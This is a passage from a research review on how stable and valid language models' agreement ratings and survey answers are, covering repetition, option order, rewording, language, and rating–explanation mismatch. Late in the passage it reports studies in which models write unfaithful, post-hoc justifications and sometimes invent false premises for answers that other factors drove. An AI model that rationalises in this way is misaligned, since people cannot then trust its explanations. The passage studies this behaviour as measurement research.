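Kour and colleagues found high repeatability in ten models, and later results mostly agree, at least for large models. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had models answer as particular survey respondents, ten times each, at a low temperature. It measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.97 on both questions tested. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.77 on one and 0.60 on the other.

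Small models can be much less consistent. In *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2025), four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each answered a 40-item values questionnaire ten times. Mistral-7B never changed an answer. Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer at least once on 52.5% of the items, Llama-3-8B on 77.5%, and GLM4-9B on all of them. This measure is strict, since a model that gives its most common answer 95% of the time would still show a change on about 40% of items. But GLM4-9B never changed its answer in a second test, where it had to choose between two actions, so its instability depended on the format.

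Mistral-7B was perfectly consistent when the prompt stayed the same, but it kept its original answer only 20.51% of the time after small changes to the prompt. A nearly deterministic model can therefore still be sensitive to small changes in wording.

The wording of a question can affect how much a model's answers vary when the question is repeated, as well as the average answer. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026), models judged the conduct in short stories three times per prompt. When the models answered in free sentences, the three judgements disagreed for 2.5% of plain questions and 4.0% of "Don't you think...?" questions.

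Ratings can also change when the same prompt is repeated at a later time. Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić, in *Personality testing of Large Language Models*, gave seven models the same questionnaires at two points in time. Llama 3 and GPT-4o gave more consistent answers than GPT-4 and Gemini did, and consistency also varied between questionnaires.

### The order and labels of the answers

The best-known evidence against survey answers from models comes from Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They put 25 questions from the US census bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and read off the probability of each answer letter. They then shuffled the answers, so that each one appeared under each letter equally often. A model that responded only to the content would now choose every letter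 equally often. The excess for the first letter is its "A-bias":

A-bias = P(the model chooses "A") − 1/*k*,

where *k* is the number of options. Every model had a substantial bias, and models with a few billion parameters or fewer had the strongest. Post-training did not remove it. For GPT-2, reversing the two answers to the question about sex was enough to turn a mostly male "population" into a mostly female one.

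Averaged over the shuffled orders, the answers of models without post-training were split almost evenly on every question. Post-trained models' answers varied more, but were still closer to an even split than to the American population's answers. GPT-4 came nearest to the population, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

Census questions are an odd test of opinions, since a model has no sex or health insurance and an even split may be its best answer. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a similar pattern on the opinion polls that Santurkar and colleagues and Durmus and colleagues had used. Models seemed to agree most with whichever groups had the most evenly divided answers. For example, Santurkar and colleagues had found that models without post-training were closest to people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants or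 Catholics. Within their categories, these groups' answers were the closest to an even split, so a model with no opinions would have produced the same result.

Khan and colleagues tested larger models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used four-option questions from international surveys, reversed the direction of the scale, and separately had the models reply with either a label or the full text of the answer. The temperature was 0, so chance played little part. Both changes shifted answers in all five models. The shift in a model's overall average often exceeded 0.114 on a scale of 0 to 1, which is the standard deviation between countries in the human data. Countries differ little on such averages, and a model would shift by 0.114 if it moved one step (0.33) in the same direction on about a third of the questions. A shift of that size is still too large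 for anyone who wants to say which country a model resembles.

In a second experiment, the models rated job applicants' cover letters written to reflect different cultural values. Changing the number of points on the scale from four to five or six had small effects, at most 0.088. Asking the models for reasons before the rating had much larger effects. Ratings of letters about long-term and short-term thinking, which had clustered around 4, then spread from 1 to 5. The ratings also changed when the model answered as an applicant instead of a hiring manager, which Khan and colleagues count as instability. This is less convincing, since real applicants and managers may well want different things from a letter.

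Their tests of extrapolation and steering are harder to interpret. For extrapolation, they grouped countries by their scores on a few cultural dimensions and checked whether the groups stayed the same when they added more dimensions. With few dimensions, the match was close to chance for both the models and the human data, so the result may reflect the dimensions more than the models. Each model also answered for a different fifth of the countries, which mixes differences between countries with differences between models. For steering, they told models to answer as people from 15 countries would. With one prompt, the models' answers lay on average 6.14 times as far apart as those of real national populations. A prompt optimised on real answers reduced this to 1.94 times. The models' answers changed with the instructions, but not in the way that answers differ between real nationalities.

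Changing the order of the answer options can alter individual answers but leave the average where it was, because the answers can move in opposite directions, as in the transport example. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a change of order altered 14.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to World Values Survey questions and 22.6% of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's. In *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian leanings, reversing the order raised the average score by only 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the effect could have been zero. Part of the difference between these results may also come from the task, because the Claude models were predicting how people described to them would answer.

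### Reworded questions

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached a more favourable verdict than the earlier studies. They had GPT-4 write about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, counting translations, and checked samples by hand and with paid annotators. They then measured four kinds of consistency:

- between paraphrases of one question
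- between different questions on one topic, such as whether euthanasia is moral and whether it should be legal
- between multiple-choice and open-ended answers to one question
- between English, Chinese, German and Japanese versions of one question.

The measure of inconsistency uses the model's probabilities for supporting and opposing something. It is 0 if these probabilities stay the same across all versions of a question, and about 0.46 if the model switches from certain support to certain opposition. Models with 34 billion parameters or more were relatively consistent in all four respects. On different questions about one topic, Llama 3 scored 0.19 on average, while 84 human participants scored 0.29.

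Models were less consistent on controversial subjects. Llama 3's inconsistency score was 0 on women's rights but about 0.4, close to the maximum, on euthanasia. It was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones, though for GPT-4o the gap was only about 17%. This is a problem for agreement ratings, because researchers mostly use them on controversial claims. Models were also generally somewhat less consistent in open-ended answers than in multiple choice.

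Two features of the measure probably make models look more consistent than they are. People's scores came from their plain answers, while models' scores came from probabilities. An undecided person who says yes and then no gets the worst possible score, but a model that moves from 55% to 45% support scores close to 0. A model can also score well by having no view. Models without post-training were mostly more consistent than their chat versions, perhaps because they tend to divide their answers evenly whatever the question, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found.

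In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) provide the best recent evidence that ratings change little when questions are reworded. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, an 18-item questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. Then they paraphrased every item and gave each model both versions ten times. The 32 scores (eight models on four scales) correlated at 0.99 between versions and differed by an average of 0.15 points on a 0-to-5 scale. The published questionnaire may be in the models' training data, but these results make it unlikely that the models were just repeating answers linked to its exact wording.

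The 0.99 correlation slightly overstates how stable the ratings are. Every model scored highest on the "enticing" scale, and stable differences between scales raise the correlation even if the differences between models are less stable. Each score also averages at least five items, so single items may have changed more. Still, a change of 0.15 is only 3% of the scale. In a separate survey of 42 multiple-choice questions, two runs of the same model gave different answers 13% of the time, compared with 22% for two different models. Lopez-Sola and colleagues shuffled the options on every run, so the 13% includes any effect of order. Claude Opus 5's answers differed between runs only 5% of the time, while DeepSeek V4 Flash's differed 21% of the time, nearly as often as answers from two different models typically do.

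### Changing the language

Sträter's project found that ratings depended on the language of the prompt, and an informal test in March 2026 suggests this is still true of much newer models. In the test, two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini) and two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the larger Claude Opus 4.6) scored a list of sensitive topics from 0 to 100 in four languages, with 20 samples for each combination of model and language. In Arabic, scores were generally lower for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and higher for Islam, Christianity and religion in general. Scores for democracy, free speech and gender equality changed comparatively little. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to give scores all 20 times in Hindi. Scores varied more between languages for the two larger models, with average standard deviations of 6.0 and 6.9 points, than for the two smaller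 ones, which both averaged 4.2. With only four models, this difference could be chance.

The prompt's wording, how "important and positive" each topic was for society, combined two questions. Religion can be important without being positive, so a translation that stresses one word over the other could raise or lower the score.

Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass Test to five models in English, Spanish and French, four times in each language. Every model was economically left of centre and socially libertarian in every language, except that GPT-3.5 was not socially libertarian in French. GPT-3.5, an old model, also moved furthest on the economic axis, from −5.65 in English to −0.87 in French, on a scale from −10 to 10. GPT-5.2, the newest, moved the other way, from −5.71 to −7.43.

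The five models' scores shifted by different amounts and in different directions, so their order changed. Four or five of the ten pairs of models, depending on the language and the axis, switched order between English and Spanish or French. On the economic axis, Mistral Large was the least left-wing of the five in English and the most left-wing in Spanish. Some of the reversals mean little, since a few of the models were almost tied.

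To find out whether the official translations were responsible, Levy Yeyati and colleagues repeated the test with machine translations. The Spanish machine translation differed from the official one on 55 of the 62 items. Of 13 shifts that had not depended on a few items, 12 held up. The thirteenth, Mistral Large's move to the left in Spanish, shrank from 1.72 to 1.19 points. With that smaller shift, it would no longer have been the most left-wing model in Spanish. So the language has an effect of its own, but the translation affects the size of a particular shift and sometimes its direction.

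Other studies suggest that language mainly affects the answers to certain questions. In *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) tested more than thirty models in eight European languages, using only human-translated survey questions and varying the order and labels of the answers. Larger post-trained models were more consistent overall. Some questions got the same answer from every model in every language, while others divided the models. All the consistent post-trained models seemed to give language-specific answers, but only to some questions. Weeber and colleagues (2026), cited by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, found negligible overall differences between five Western European languages on 239 statements from voting guides. Differences may therefore be easier to find with Arabic or Hindi than with German or Italian, and with some topics than with others.

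### Error or a real difference

Whether a shift in ratings between languages counts as error depends on what a researcher wants to show. A lower score in Arabic than in English is a problem for the claim that a model has one position on abortion. But a researcher studying what Arabic speakers get when they ask the model may need the Arabic score, and averaging it with the English score would hide it.

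To count as a real difference in what the model expresses, a shift in ratings between languages should be larger than the variation between repeats. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), where models played survey respondents, changing the questionnaire's language moved the average answer to an item by 0.26 points, about five times as much as repeating the survey did. The shift should also persist when the questions are translated again, as most of those found by Levy Yeyati and colleagues did, and when they are reworded within each language. If a model answers two Spanish paraphrases differently, its answers don't establish a Spanish position that differs from its English one. Labat and colleagues found language-specific answers in the models that were otherwise consistent, which makes general inconsistency a less likely explanation.

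Even when a model's answers really do differ between languages, the difference may not reflect the opinions of the people who speak them. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) compares 332,640 answers, given by 10 models to 63 survey items in 11 languages, with those of people in the corresponding countries. Changing the language changed the answers, but telling the model to answer from a country's perspective brought them closer to that country's values than using its language did. Doing both worked no better than giving the instruction in English. Whatever the prompt, the answers remained closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

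According to Levy Yeyati and colleagues, Helwe and colleagues (2025) found that changing the language moved models' Political Compass positions about two and a half times as far as assigning a nationality did. This seems to conflict with the result in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, which measures whether models' answers moved towards those of the right people. Helwe and colleagues instead measured how far the answers moved, which helps to explain the difference.

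*LLMs and Cultural Values* takes no position on whether models should answer differently in different languages. Doing so might suit local values better, but it makes the model less consistent. Levy Yeyati and colleagues are more worried, because users who read only Spanish cannot see what the same product tells English speakers, and most audits of political bias use English. A company would therefore have more reason to correct a slant in English than in other languages. Levy Yeyati and colleagues did not have the data to test whether companies behave this way.

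### Whether people shift as much

Defenders of ratings can reply that people's answers also depend on wording. Survey researchers have known for decades that people prefer options near the top of a written list, and that they answer differently when a question says "forbid" instead of "not allow". If polls are useful despite this, ratings might be too.

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested whether changes to a question shift models' answers in the same way as people's. They changed questions from Pew polls in five ways known to move people's answers in a particular direction: inviting agreement, replacing "not allowed" with "forbidden", reversing the options, adding "Don't know" beside a midpoint, and removing the midpoint. They also misspelt words in three ways, which people mostly ignore. This gave 2,578 pairs of questions, and nine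 models answered each question 50 times.

None of the nine models shifted its answers as people do on all five changes to the questions, and misspellings significantly shifted the answers of every model. The Llama 2 chat models, which were further trained on human feedback, reacted less to changes of wording than the versions without that training, but more to misspellings. Where misspellings affected both versions, the effect was on average 81% larger in the chat model. People with firm opinions are harder to sway by wording, but in seven of the nine models, how certain the model was of an answer made no difference to how far the answer shifted.

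These models therefore give the reply only limited support. Their answers shifted for different reasons from people's, so the corrections pollsters have developed for people may not work on them. But Tjuatja and colleagues could not say whether the models' answers shifted further than people's, because they compared the models with known human tendencies rather than with new human answers to the same questions. On that point, the results from Moore and colleagues' human participants favour the defenders, subject to the reservation about how the scores were computed. The nine models Tjuatja and colleagues tested, from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation, are also long out of date.

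### When the claim changes but the rating does not

In every test so far, a steady rating counts as a good result, but a model's ratings can also stay steady because it misses a change that matters. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested for this by altering a few words in 30 moral scenarios so that the meaning changed a great deal. They had 374 people rate either the original or the altered scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and had four models rate both versions ten times.

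| Scenario | Change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard | To "shave" him, not "shame" him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free prisoners | "Rightfully", not "wrongfully", convicted | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Finding an expensive briefcase | Looking for its key, not its owner | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Setting traps to kill animals | Rats, not stray cats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

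GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated with people's at 0.99 on the original scenarios but only 0.53 on the altered ones. Across the 30 scenarios, people's average ratings moved by 2.20 points, while those of GPT-4o-mini, which the paper calls GPT-4, moved by 0.42. The other models' shifts were somewhat closer to people's. GPT-3.5's ratings moved by 0.75 points, Llama 3.1 70B's by 1.18, and those of Centaur, a version of Llama trained on the results of psychology experiments, by 1.25. Larger shifts were not always an improvement, because the models' ratings often moved on different scenarios from the ones where people's did.

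Schröder and colleagues argue that language models generalise from similar text instead of similar meaning. Their results for GPT-4o-mini fit this claim, but that model was small even in 2025, and the differences between the four models suggest that they do not all have the same fault. Some of the altered scenarios are also strange enough to look like typing errors, which a helpful assistant might silently correct, although the instructions warned that odd wording was intentional.

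The experiment still shows that the usual tests of stability are incomplete. GPT-4o-mini's ratings moved by about 5% of the scale when the meaning changed, while ratings from the models tested by Lopez-Sola and colleagues moved by 3% when the meaning stayed the same. The figures are not strictly comparable, because one comes from single scenarios and the other from averages over several items, but they show that a small shift can occur whether or not the meaning changes. To count a small shift as evidence of a stable position, a researcher would also have to show that the same model's ratings move when the claim changes.

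### What averaging repairs and what it hides

Researchers usually deal with sensitivity to wording by asking each question in many ways and averaging the ratings. *Measuring the Machine* uses between 6 and 20 versions of each question and reports more stable results.

With option order, averaging also has a side effect. Suppose a model has to answer yes or no. With probability *b* it picks whichever answer has the label "A", and otherwise it answers by content, saying yes with probability *s*. If "Yes" is option A, the model says yes with probability *b* + (1 − *b*)*s*. If "Yes" is option B, the probability is (1 − *b*)*s*. The average over both orders is

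*b*/2 + (1 − *b*)*s*.

With *b* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.9, the model says yes 96% of the time in one order and 36% in the other, for an average of 66%. Averaging cancels the preference for "A" but makes a strong leaning look mild. A model with no such preference and a real leaning of 66% would get the same score. If *b* is close to 1, the average is close to 50% whatever the model's leaning. An almost even split, like the ones Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found, can therefore come from a model with no leaning or from one that has a leaning but nearly always picks "A".

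Readers can tell the two apart if the researcher reports the result for each order, but not from the published average alone. In this simple case, *b* is the difference between the two results, 0.96 − 0.36, and readers can use *b* and the average to calculate *s* = 0.9.

An average across languages or wordings can also misrepresent what users see, because each user asks in one language and with one wording. If a model rates a claim at 7 in English and 3 in Arabic, the average of 5 suggests that the model is neutral, but neither English nor Arabic users will get a neutral answer.

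Averaging ratings across paraphrases also does not help when a model misses a change of meaning. GPT-4o-mini might well have rated twenty paraphrases of the sentence about shaving an elder at about −3.8, and the small spread would have made the rating look trustworthy.

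## Whether the rating matches the model's own explanation

A model can consistently give a rating that conflicts with its own explanation. Many researchers therefore ask for an explanation along with the rating. Sträter did this and noticed that some of GPT-3.5's ratings contradicted its explanations. When the two clearly contradict each other, at least one of them misstates the model's position. A match is much weaker evidence that the rating is accurate, because a model can write a plausible explanation for almost any rating.

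### How a model can oppose a claim and rate it 8

Suppose a model rates its agreement with the car ban at 8 out of 9, then explains that bans hurt shopkeepers and that cities should avoid them. Several faults could produce this reply, and each affects the rest of the data differently.

The model may have read the scale backwards, with 1 as the top mark. If so, 10 − *r* would fit its explanations better than the rating *r* on nearly every claim. To prevent this, a grading prompt in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) includes a warning in capitals that 1.0 is always the best score. This applies even to faults such as repetition, where a high score would more naturally mean a lot of repetition.

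If the rating and the explanation conflict only on negated claims, the more likely cause is that the model missed the negation. For example, it may rate "Cities should not ban private cars" at 8 and then write in favour of a ban. GPT-4o-mini made similar mistakes in the experiment by Schröder and colleagues.

A model's rating sometimes reflects something other than agreement. Both ends of an agreement scale usually include the word "strongly", so a model that strongly opposes a claim might pick a high number to show how strongly it feels or how important the subject is. It would then give high ratings to both a claim and its opposite. An acquiescent model would do the same, but it would also agree with both claims in its explanations.

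There is some evidence that a model's rating can track something other than what it was asked to rate. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight open models rate states such as how happy or interested they were during a conversation. They compared each rating with probes, which measure these states from the model's internal activity. The rating was most closely associated with the probe for the same state in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. Llama 3.1 8B's happiness ratings, for example, were associated far more strongly with the interest probe (coefficient of 0.77) than with the happiness probe (0.10). These were small models rating feelings rather than claims, so the result shows only that agreement ratings could have the same problem.

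A model may also write a balanced paragraph but give an extreme rating, perhaps because it applies different standards to the two. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes something similar in mathematics grading, where in two of its cases a model judge identified the student's key error but still gave too high a score. Models also tend to repeat the same number. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), 43 model versions gave numbers from 1 to 10. The most common answer was 7 for 38 of them, and on average a model gave its most common answer about 94% of the time. If this tendency carries over to agreement scales, a model's ratings will look like mild agreement with everything.

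Finally, the rating may contradict the explanation because of random sampling. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 model judges scored the same texts ten times each, and at least one score in five differed from the judge's most frequent score for that text. Random variation causes contradictions mainly when the usual rating is near the midpoint, where a small change can switch it between agreement and disagreement. Averaging repeated ratings removes this cause but not the others.

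### Whether the number or the explanation comes first

Let *q* be the prompt, *r* the rating and *e* the explanation. A model that gives the number first produces the pair with probability

P(*r* | *q*) · P(*e* | *q*, *r*),

so it picks the number from the prompt alone and then writes an explanation to fit. If it happens to draw an 8 from a distribution centred on 5, it will usually go on to defend the 8. With the explanation first, the probability is

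P(*e* | *q*) · P(*r* | *q*, *e*),

and the number depends on the text, including any one-sided argument that the model happened to start with. Neither order gives two independent readings of the same leaning.

A prompt in *BoRP* (2026) instructs the model to formulate a rationale, base a score on it, and then print the score before the rationale. A model can follow these steps only if it reasons in a separate text before its visible reply. Many current models do this, so the order of the visible reply may not show whether the score or the reasoning came first.

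In *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement*, Jia, Komma and colleagues (2024) had Falcon-7B, a small open model, rate how satisfied users were with a chatbot. The model gave its rating either before or after its analysis. When the rating came first, it did not always agree with the reasons that followed, but when the analysis came first, the two consistently agreed. The rating-first scores were nearly constant, so they were bound to clash with some of the explanations. The model rated only 1% of the satisfactory dialogues as satisfactory when the rating came first, compared with 39% when the analysis did. The analysis-first prompt also listed four things to consider, so the order may not be the only reason for the improvement.

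Other experiments show less advantage in asking for the explanation before the rating. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, found neither order clearly better when GPT-3.5 rated summaries and chatbot replies. For the coherence of summaries, the correlation with human ratings was 0.34 when the model gave only a number, 0.56 when it explained the number afterwards and 0.64 when it explained first. Asking for an explanation can therefore change the rating even when the explanation comes afterwards, which is surprising because the model cannot use an explanation it has not yet written. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model that has to explain its rating picks a number that is easier to explain. In *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (2025), a model trained to grade essays gave both better scores and better explanations when the score came first.

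In these grading tasks, human ratings show which order works better. A contested claim has no correct rating, so an experiment can show only whether the order changes the answer. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three open models that played American residents answering questions about affordable housing near their homes. Each model answered 90 matched prompts in three formats: a choice alone, a choice followed by an explanation, and an explanation followed by a choice. The table gives the share of choices that differed from those made without an explanation.

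| Model | Explanation after the choice | Explanation before the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% |

The middle column shows roughly how much the answers vary by chance. Chance variation accounts for most of the change in Phi-4's answers but very little of the change in the other two models' answers. On a four-point scale, explaining first lowered Gemma's average support by 0.36 points and Qwen's by 0.16. Phi-4's average barely moved, because about as many of its choices became more supportive as less. All three models mentioned the distance to the planned housing more often when they explained first, so writing an explanation may give that distance more influence on the answer than it would otherwise have had.

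Models that always reason before answering should be less affected. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) provides some support for this in a study of models' choices between risky options. Asking for an explanation changed the choices of ordinary chat models, but more than half of the reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, stayed stable.

### More reasoning before the answer

Kour and colleagues found that more reasoning made models' stated opinions less steady when a question was repeated, though reasoning alone lowered repeatability by at most 0.04. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a model's first answer were a hasty guess. They suggest that the model may follow a different line of argument each time.

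Models' answers to different questions on the same topic became slightly more consistent after the models had a chance to reconsider. Nine of the ten models scored higher on this measure than when they answered directly. Llama 3.3 70B, the least consistent, rose from 0.36 to 0.47, perhaps partly because its answers also became milder.

The models still took sides when they reasoned. Kour and colleagues' index of how strongly a model takes sides runs from 0 to 1. The models scored between 0.36 and 0.79 when they answered directly and between 0.44 and 0.69 when they reasoned. With reasoning, six models took sides more strongly and four less strongly. GPT-4o rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Such increases may come partly from fewer refusals.

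Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on 100 moral scenarios with their reasoning mode off and on. The models also named the ethical framework behind each verdict, such as utilitarianism. Turning on reasoning changed between 1% and 9% of a model's verdicts and between 9% and 19% of its frameworks. The stated framework was thus less stable than the verdict it was supposed to support, although some of these changes are chance, since the framework also varied more than the verdict when the test was repeated with the same settings.

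Madur's models reasoned at very different lengths, from an average of 33 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2,639 for Qwen3.5. Claude changed only 1% of its verdicts, but it had hardly reasoned. On the 21 scenarios that had divided the models, the average number of pairs of models that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. As in Kour and colleagues' results, reasoning seems to have brought the models closer, though 21 scenarios are too few to be sure.

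### First-token probabilities and written answers

Researchers who read a rating from the model's probabilities assume that the reply would begin with the rating. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested this assumption on six chat models, using 414 questions from the collection used by Santurkar and colleagues. They compared the most probable answer letter at the start of the reply with the answer in the full text. The two differed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% of the time for the largest.

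Refusals, which the first-token method can hide, caused many of these mismatches. The smallest Llama 2 model refused up to about half of the questions. A reply can also open with a word such as "Sure". A considerable share of the mismatches did not involve refusals. When the prompt included a sample question with the answer "C", the first-token method gave "C" about 85% of the time for Llama 2 70B, while the written answers were spread more evenly.

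Written answers also changed less in five of the six models when Wang and colleagues shuffled the options. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the strong preference for the letter "A" using first-token probabilities, so their evidence against ratings may overstate how much option order affects the answers that users see.

The mismatch can be much smaller. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) compared written ratings with probability-weighted ones for general statements such as "tigers have stripes". The correlation was between 0.77 and 0.99, depending on the model and the question, and nearly all the probability fell on valid answers. A problem remains when a model writes a number such as 85 in pieces, because the most likely first piece may not begin the most likely number. This cannot happen on a scale of 1 to 9, where every rating is a single digit.

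### Counting contradictions

To measure contradiction, a researcher can give the explanation to a judge, either a person or a model, who cannot see the rating. The researcher first deletes any phrase that reveals the rating, such as "I lean towards an 8". The judge then assigns a stance *s* on the same scale from 1 to 9. The rating and the explanation contradict each other if they fall on opposite sides of the midpoint, that is, if

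(*r* − 5)(*s* − 5) < 0.

Here is an invented example with five claims about transport:

| Claim | Rating *r* | Judged stance *s* | (*r* − 5)(*s* − 5) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban cars from city centres | 8 | 2 | −9 | 6 |
| Subsidise trains | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Lower the motorway speed limit | 4 | 6 | −1 | 2 |
| Charge residents for parking | 9 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Build more cycle lanes | 7 | 7 | 4 | 0 |

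Two of the five products are negative, so the contradiction rate is 40%. The mean gap is 13/5, or 2.6 points. Both figures are needed because the rate counts the slight disagreement about speed limits the same as the serious one about cars, and it leaves out parking charges, where the model gave a rating of 9 but a balanced explanation. The mean gap includes the parking case but does not show whether a rating and its explanation are on opposite sides. The signed difference, *r* − *s*, averages 1.8, so this model's ratings are on average more favourable than its explanations.

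A low contradiction rate can also arise by chance. If 90% of a model's ratings and 90% of its explanations support the claim, but the two are unrelated, they will contradict each other in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases. A rate of 18% would therefore not be evidence of a connection. Using equal numbers of claims that the model supports and opposes would raise the chance rate to 50% and make the test more informative.

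The judge also makes mistakes. When Wang and colleagues used an untrained Mistral model to match replies to the answer options, it was right 35% of the time. Four examples raised this to 72%, and training on 80 hand-labelled replies raised it to 96%. Current models should need less help, but a researcher still has to check the judge against human labels. Different judges may also use a scale differently. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models score 1,946 companies' conference calls on 13 measures. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.52, but it was 0.85 for sentiment, probably the measure most like a stance.

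No such contradiction rate seems to be available for the agreement ratings of models released in 2026, and the older evidence is limited. Jia and colleagues reported mismatches but did not count them. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024) found that the tone of ChatGPT's comments on essays correlated only weakly with its scores. Tone is a crude measure, though, because a grader can criticise a good essay harshly.

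### People's ratings and comments

Requiring no gap between a model's rating and its explanation is probably too strict, because people's ratings and comments also diverge. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026) used a survey in which nearly 10,000 baseball fans rated a day at the stadium from 0 to 10. The survey then showed each fan their rating and asked for the reason. GPT-4.1, which did not see the ratings, estimated each one from the fan's comment.

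The estimate was within one point of the fan's rating 67% of the time and matched it exactly 36% of the time. On average, it was about a point too low. GPT-4.1 gave the same estimate in all three runs for 87% of the comments, so random variation explains little of the gap. Hong and colleagues argue that the rating sums up the whole day, while the comment describes whatever stood out, such as long queues or expensive parking. Some of the gap may also come from how the model assigns ratings, since models often use the ends of a scale too little.

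*The signal is the ceiling* (2026), which also studies fans' comments, describes a fan who gave the day an 8 while the model estimated a 4 from the text. The fan had probably just given an unpleasant incident less weight than the model did, and had not stated in the comment how much weight it deserved. The test above, with 5 as the midpoint of the scale, would still count this as a contradiction. A language model could likewise support a car ban overall but use its explanation to list the objections. Before calling such a mismatch a fault, a researcher should check whether the explanation reaches a conclusion or only raises problems.

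Human judges do not settle whether a rating matches an explanation either, because people can categorise the same text differently. Hong and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Glazier, Boydstun and Feezell in which survey respondents categorised their own written answers. Their choices agreed only modestly with those of trained researchers (a kappa of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

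### Why a match is weak evidence

An explanation can match the rating without being the reason for it. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. According to *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that models write elaborate justifications for answers that depended on superficial features of the prompt. The sample answer "C" in Wang and colleagues' prompt is such a feature. A model that picks option C because of the sample answer can still write a fluent defence of that option.

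This also occurs without a planted hint. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found that models gave contradictory justifications on realistic prompts because they leaned towards saying yes or no. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports a rate of 7% to 13% for such rationalisation in the commercial models they tested. This is not a contradiction rate in the sense used above, because each answer can fit its own explanation.

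Asking for the explanation before the rating does not guarantee that the explanation is faithful. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers could read a model's final answer from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. When they altered this activity to favour a wrong answer, the model often switched to that answer. It sometimes made up false premises to support the answer, and sometimes gave reasons from which the answer did not follow.

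Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found a similar effect for opinions. They had Qwen2.5-14B judge 175 value statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and found one direction in its internal activity that closely tracked its support for them (a correlation of 0.89). Pushing the activity along this direction raised or lowered the model's ratings on a scale of 0 to 9. When the model evaluated a controversial statement in free text, the push also changed whether it argued for or against the statement and which facts it chose as support.

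The conclusion moved more than the reasoning did, with slopes of 0.79 and 0.47 respectively. A balanced explanation may therefore sometimes accompany a firm conclusion because the same internal push affects the conclusion more. When Lu and colleagues pushed the model towards a wrong answer on a factual question, it sometimes gave correct reasons and then an answer that contradicted them.

This experiment gives the measurement view some support, since a single internal quantity affected both the rating and the explanation. Changing this quantity also changed the ratings, which counts in the view's favor on Borsboom and colleagues' account of validity. But the quantity is very general. It also affected whether the model called news headlines positive, and its direction was almost identical to the one that separated true from false statements about the order of letters in the alphabet. It therefore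 looks more like assent to whatever sentence is in the prompt than like a value about abortion. When a rating and an explanation match, they may both express this momentary assent, which a different wording could change.

Two models can also use the same scale differently even when each rating matches its explanation. Boustanifar and Mansouri describe two models that scored a retailer's political risk from the same conference call about import tariffs. An OpenAI model cited the tariff discussion and gave 0.75. A Qwen model acknowledged the discussion but did not consider it a significant political risk, and gave 0.00. Each number fits its explanation, so both models would pass a check for contradictions, even though they applied different standards for what counts as political risk. Models could likewise apply different standards for how much support deserves a 7.

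### Taking the number from the text

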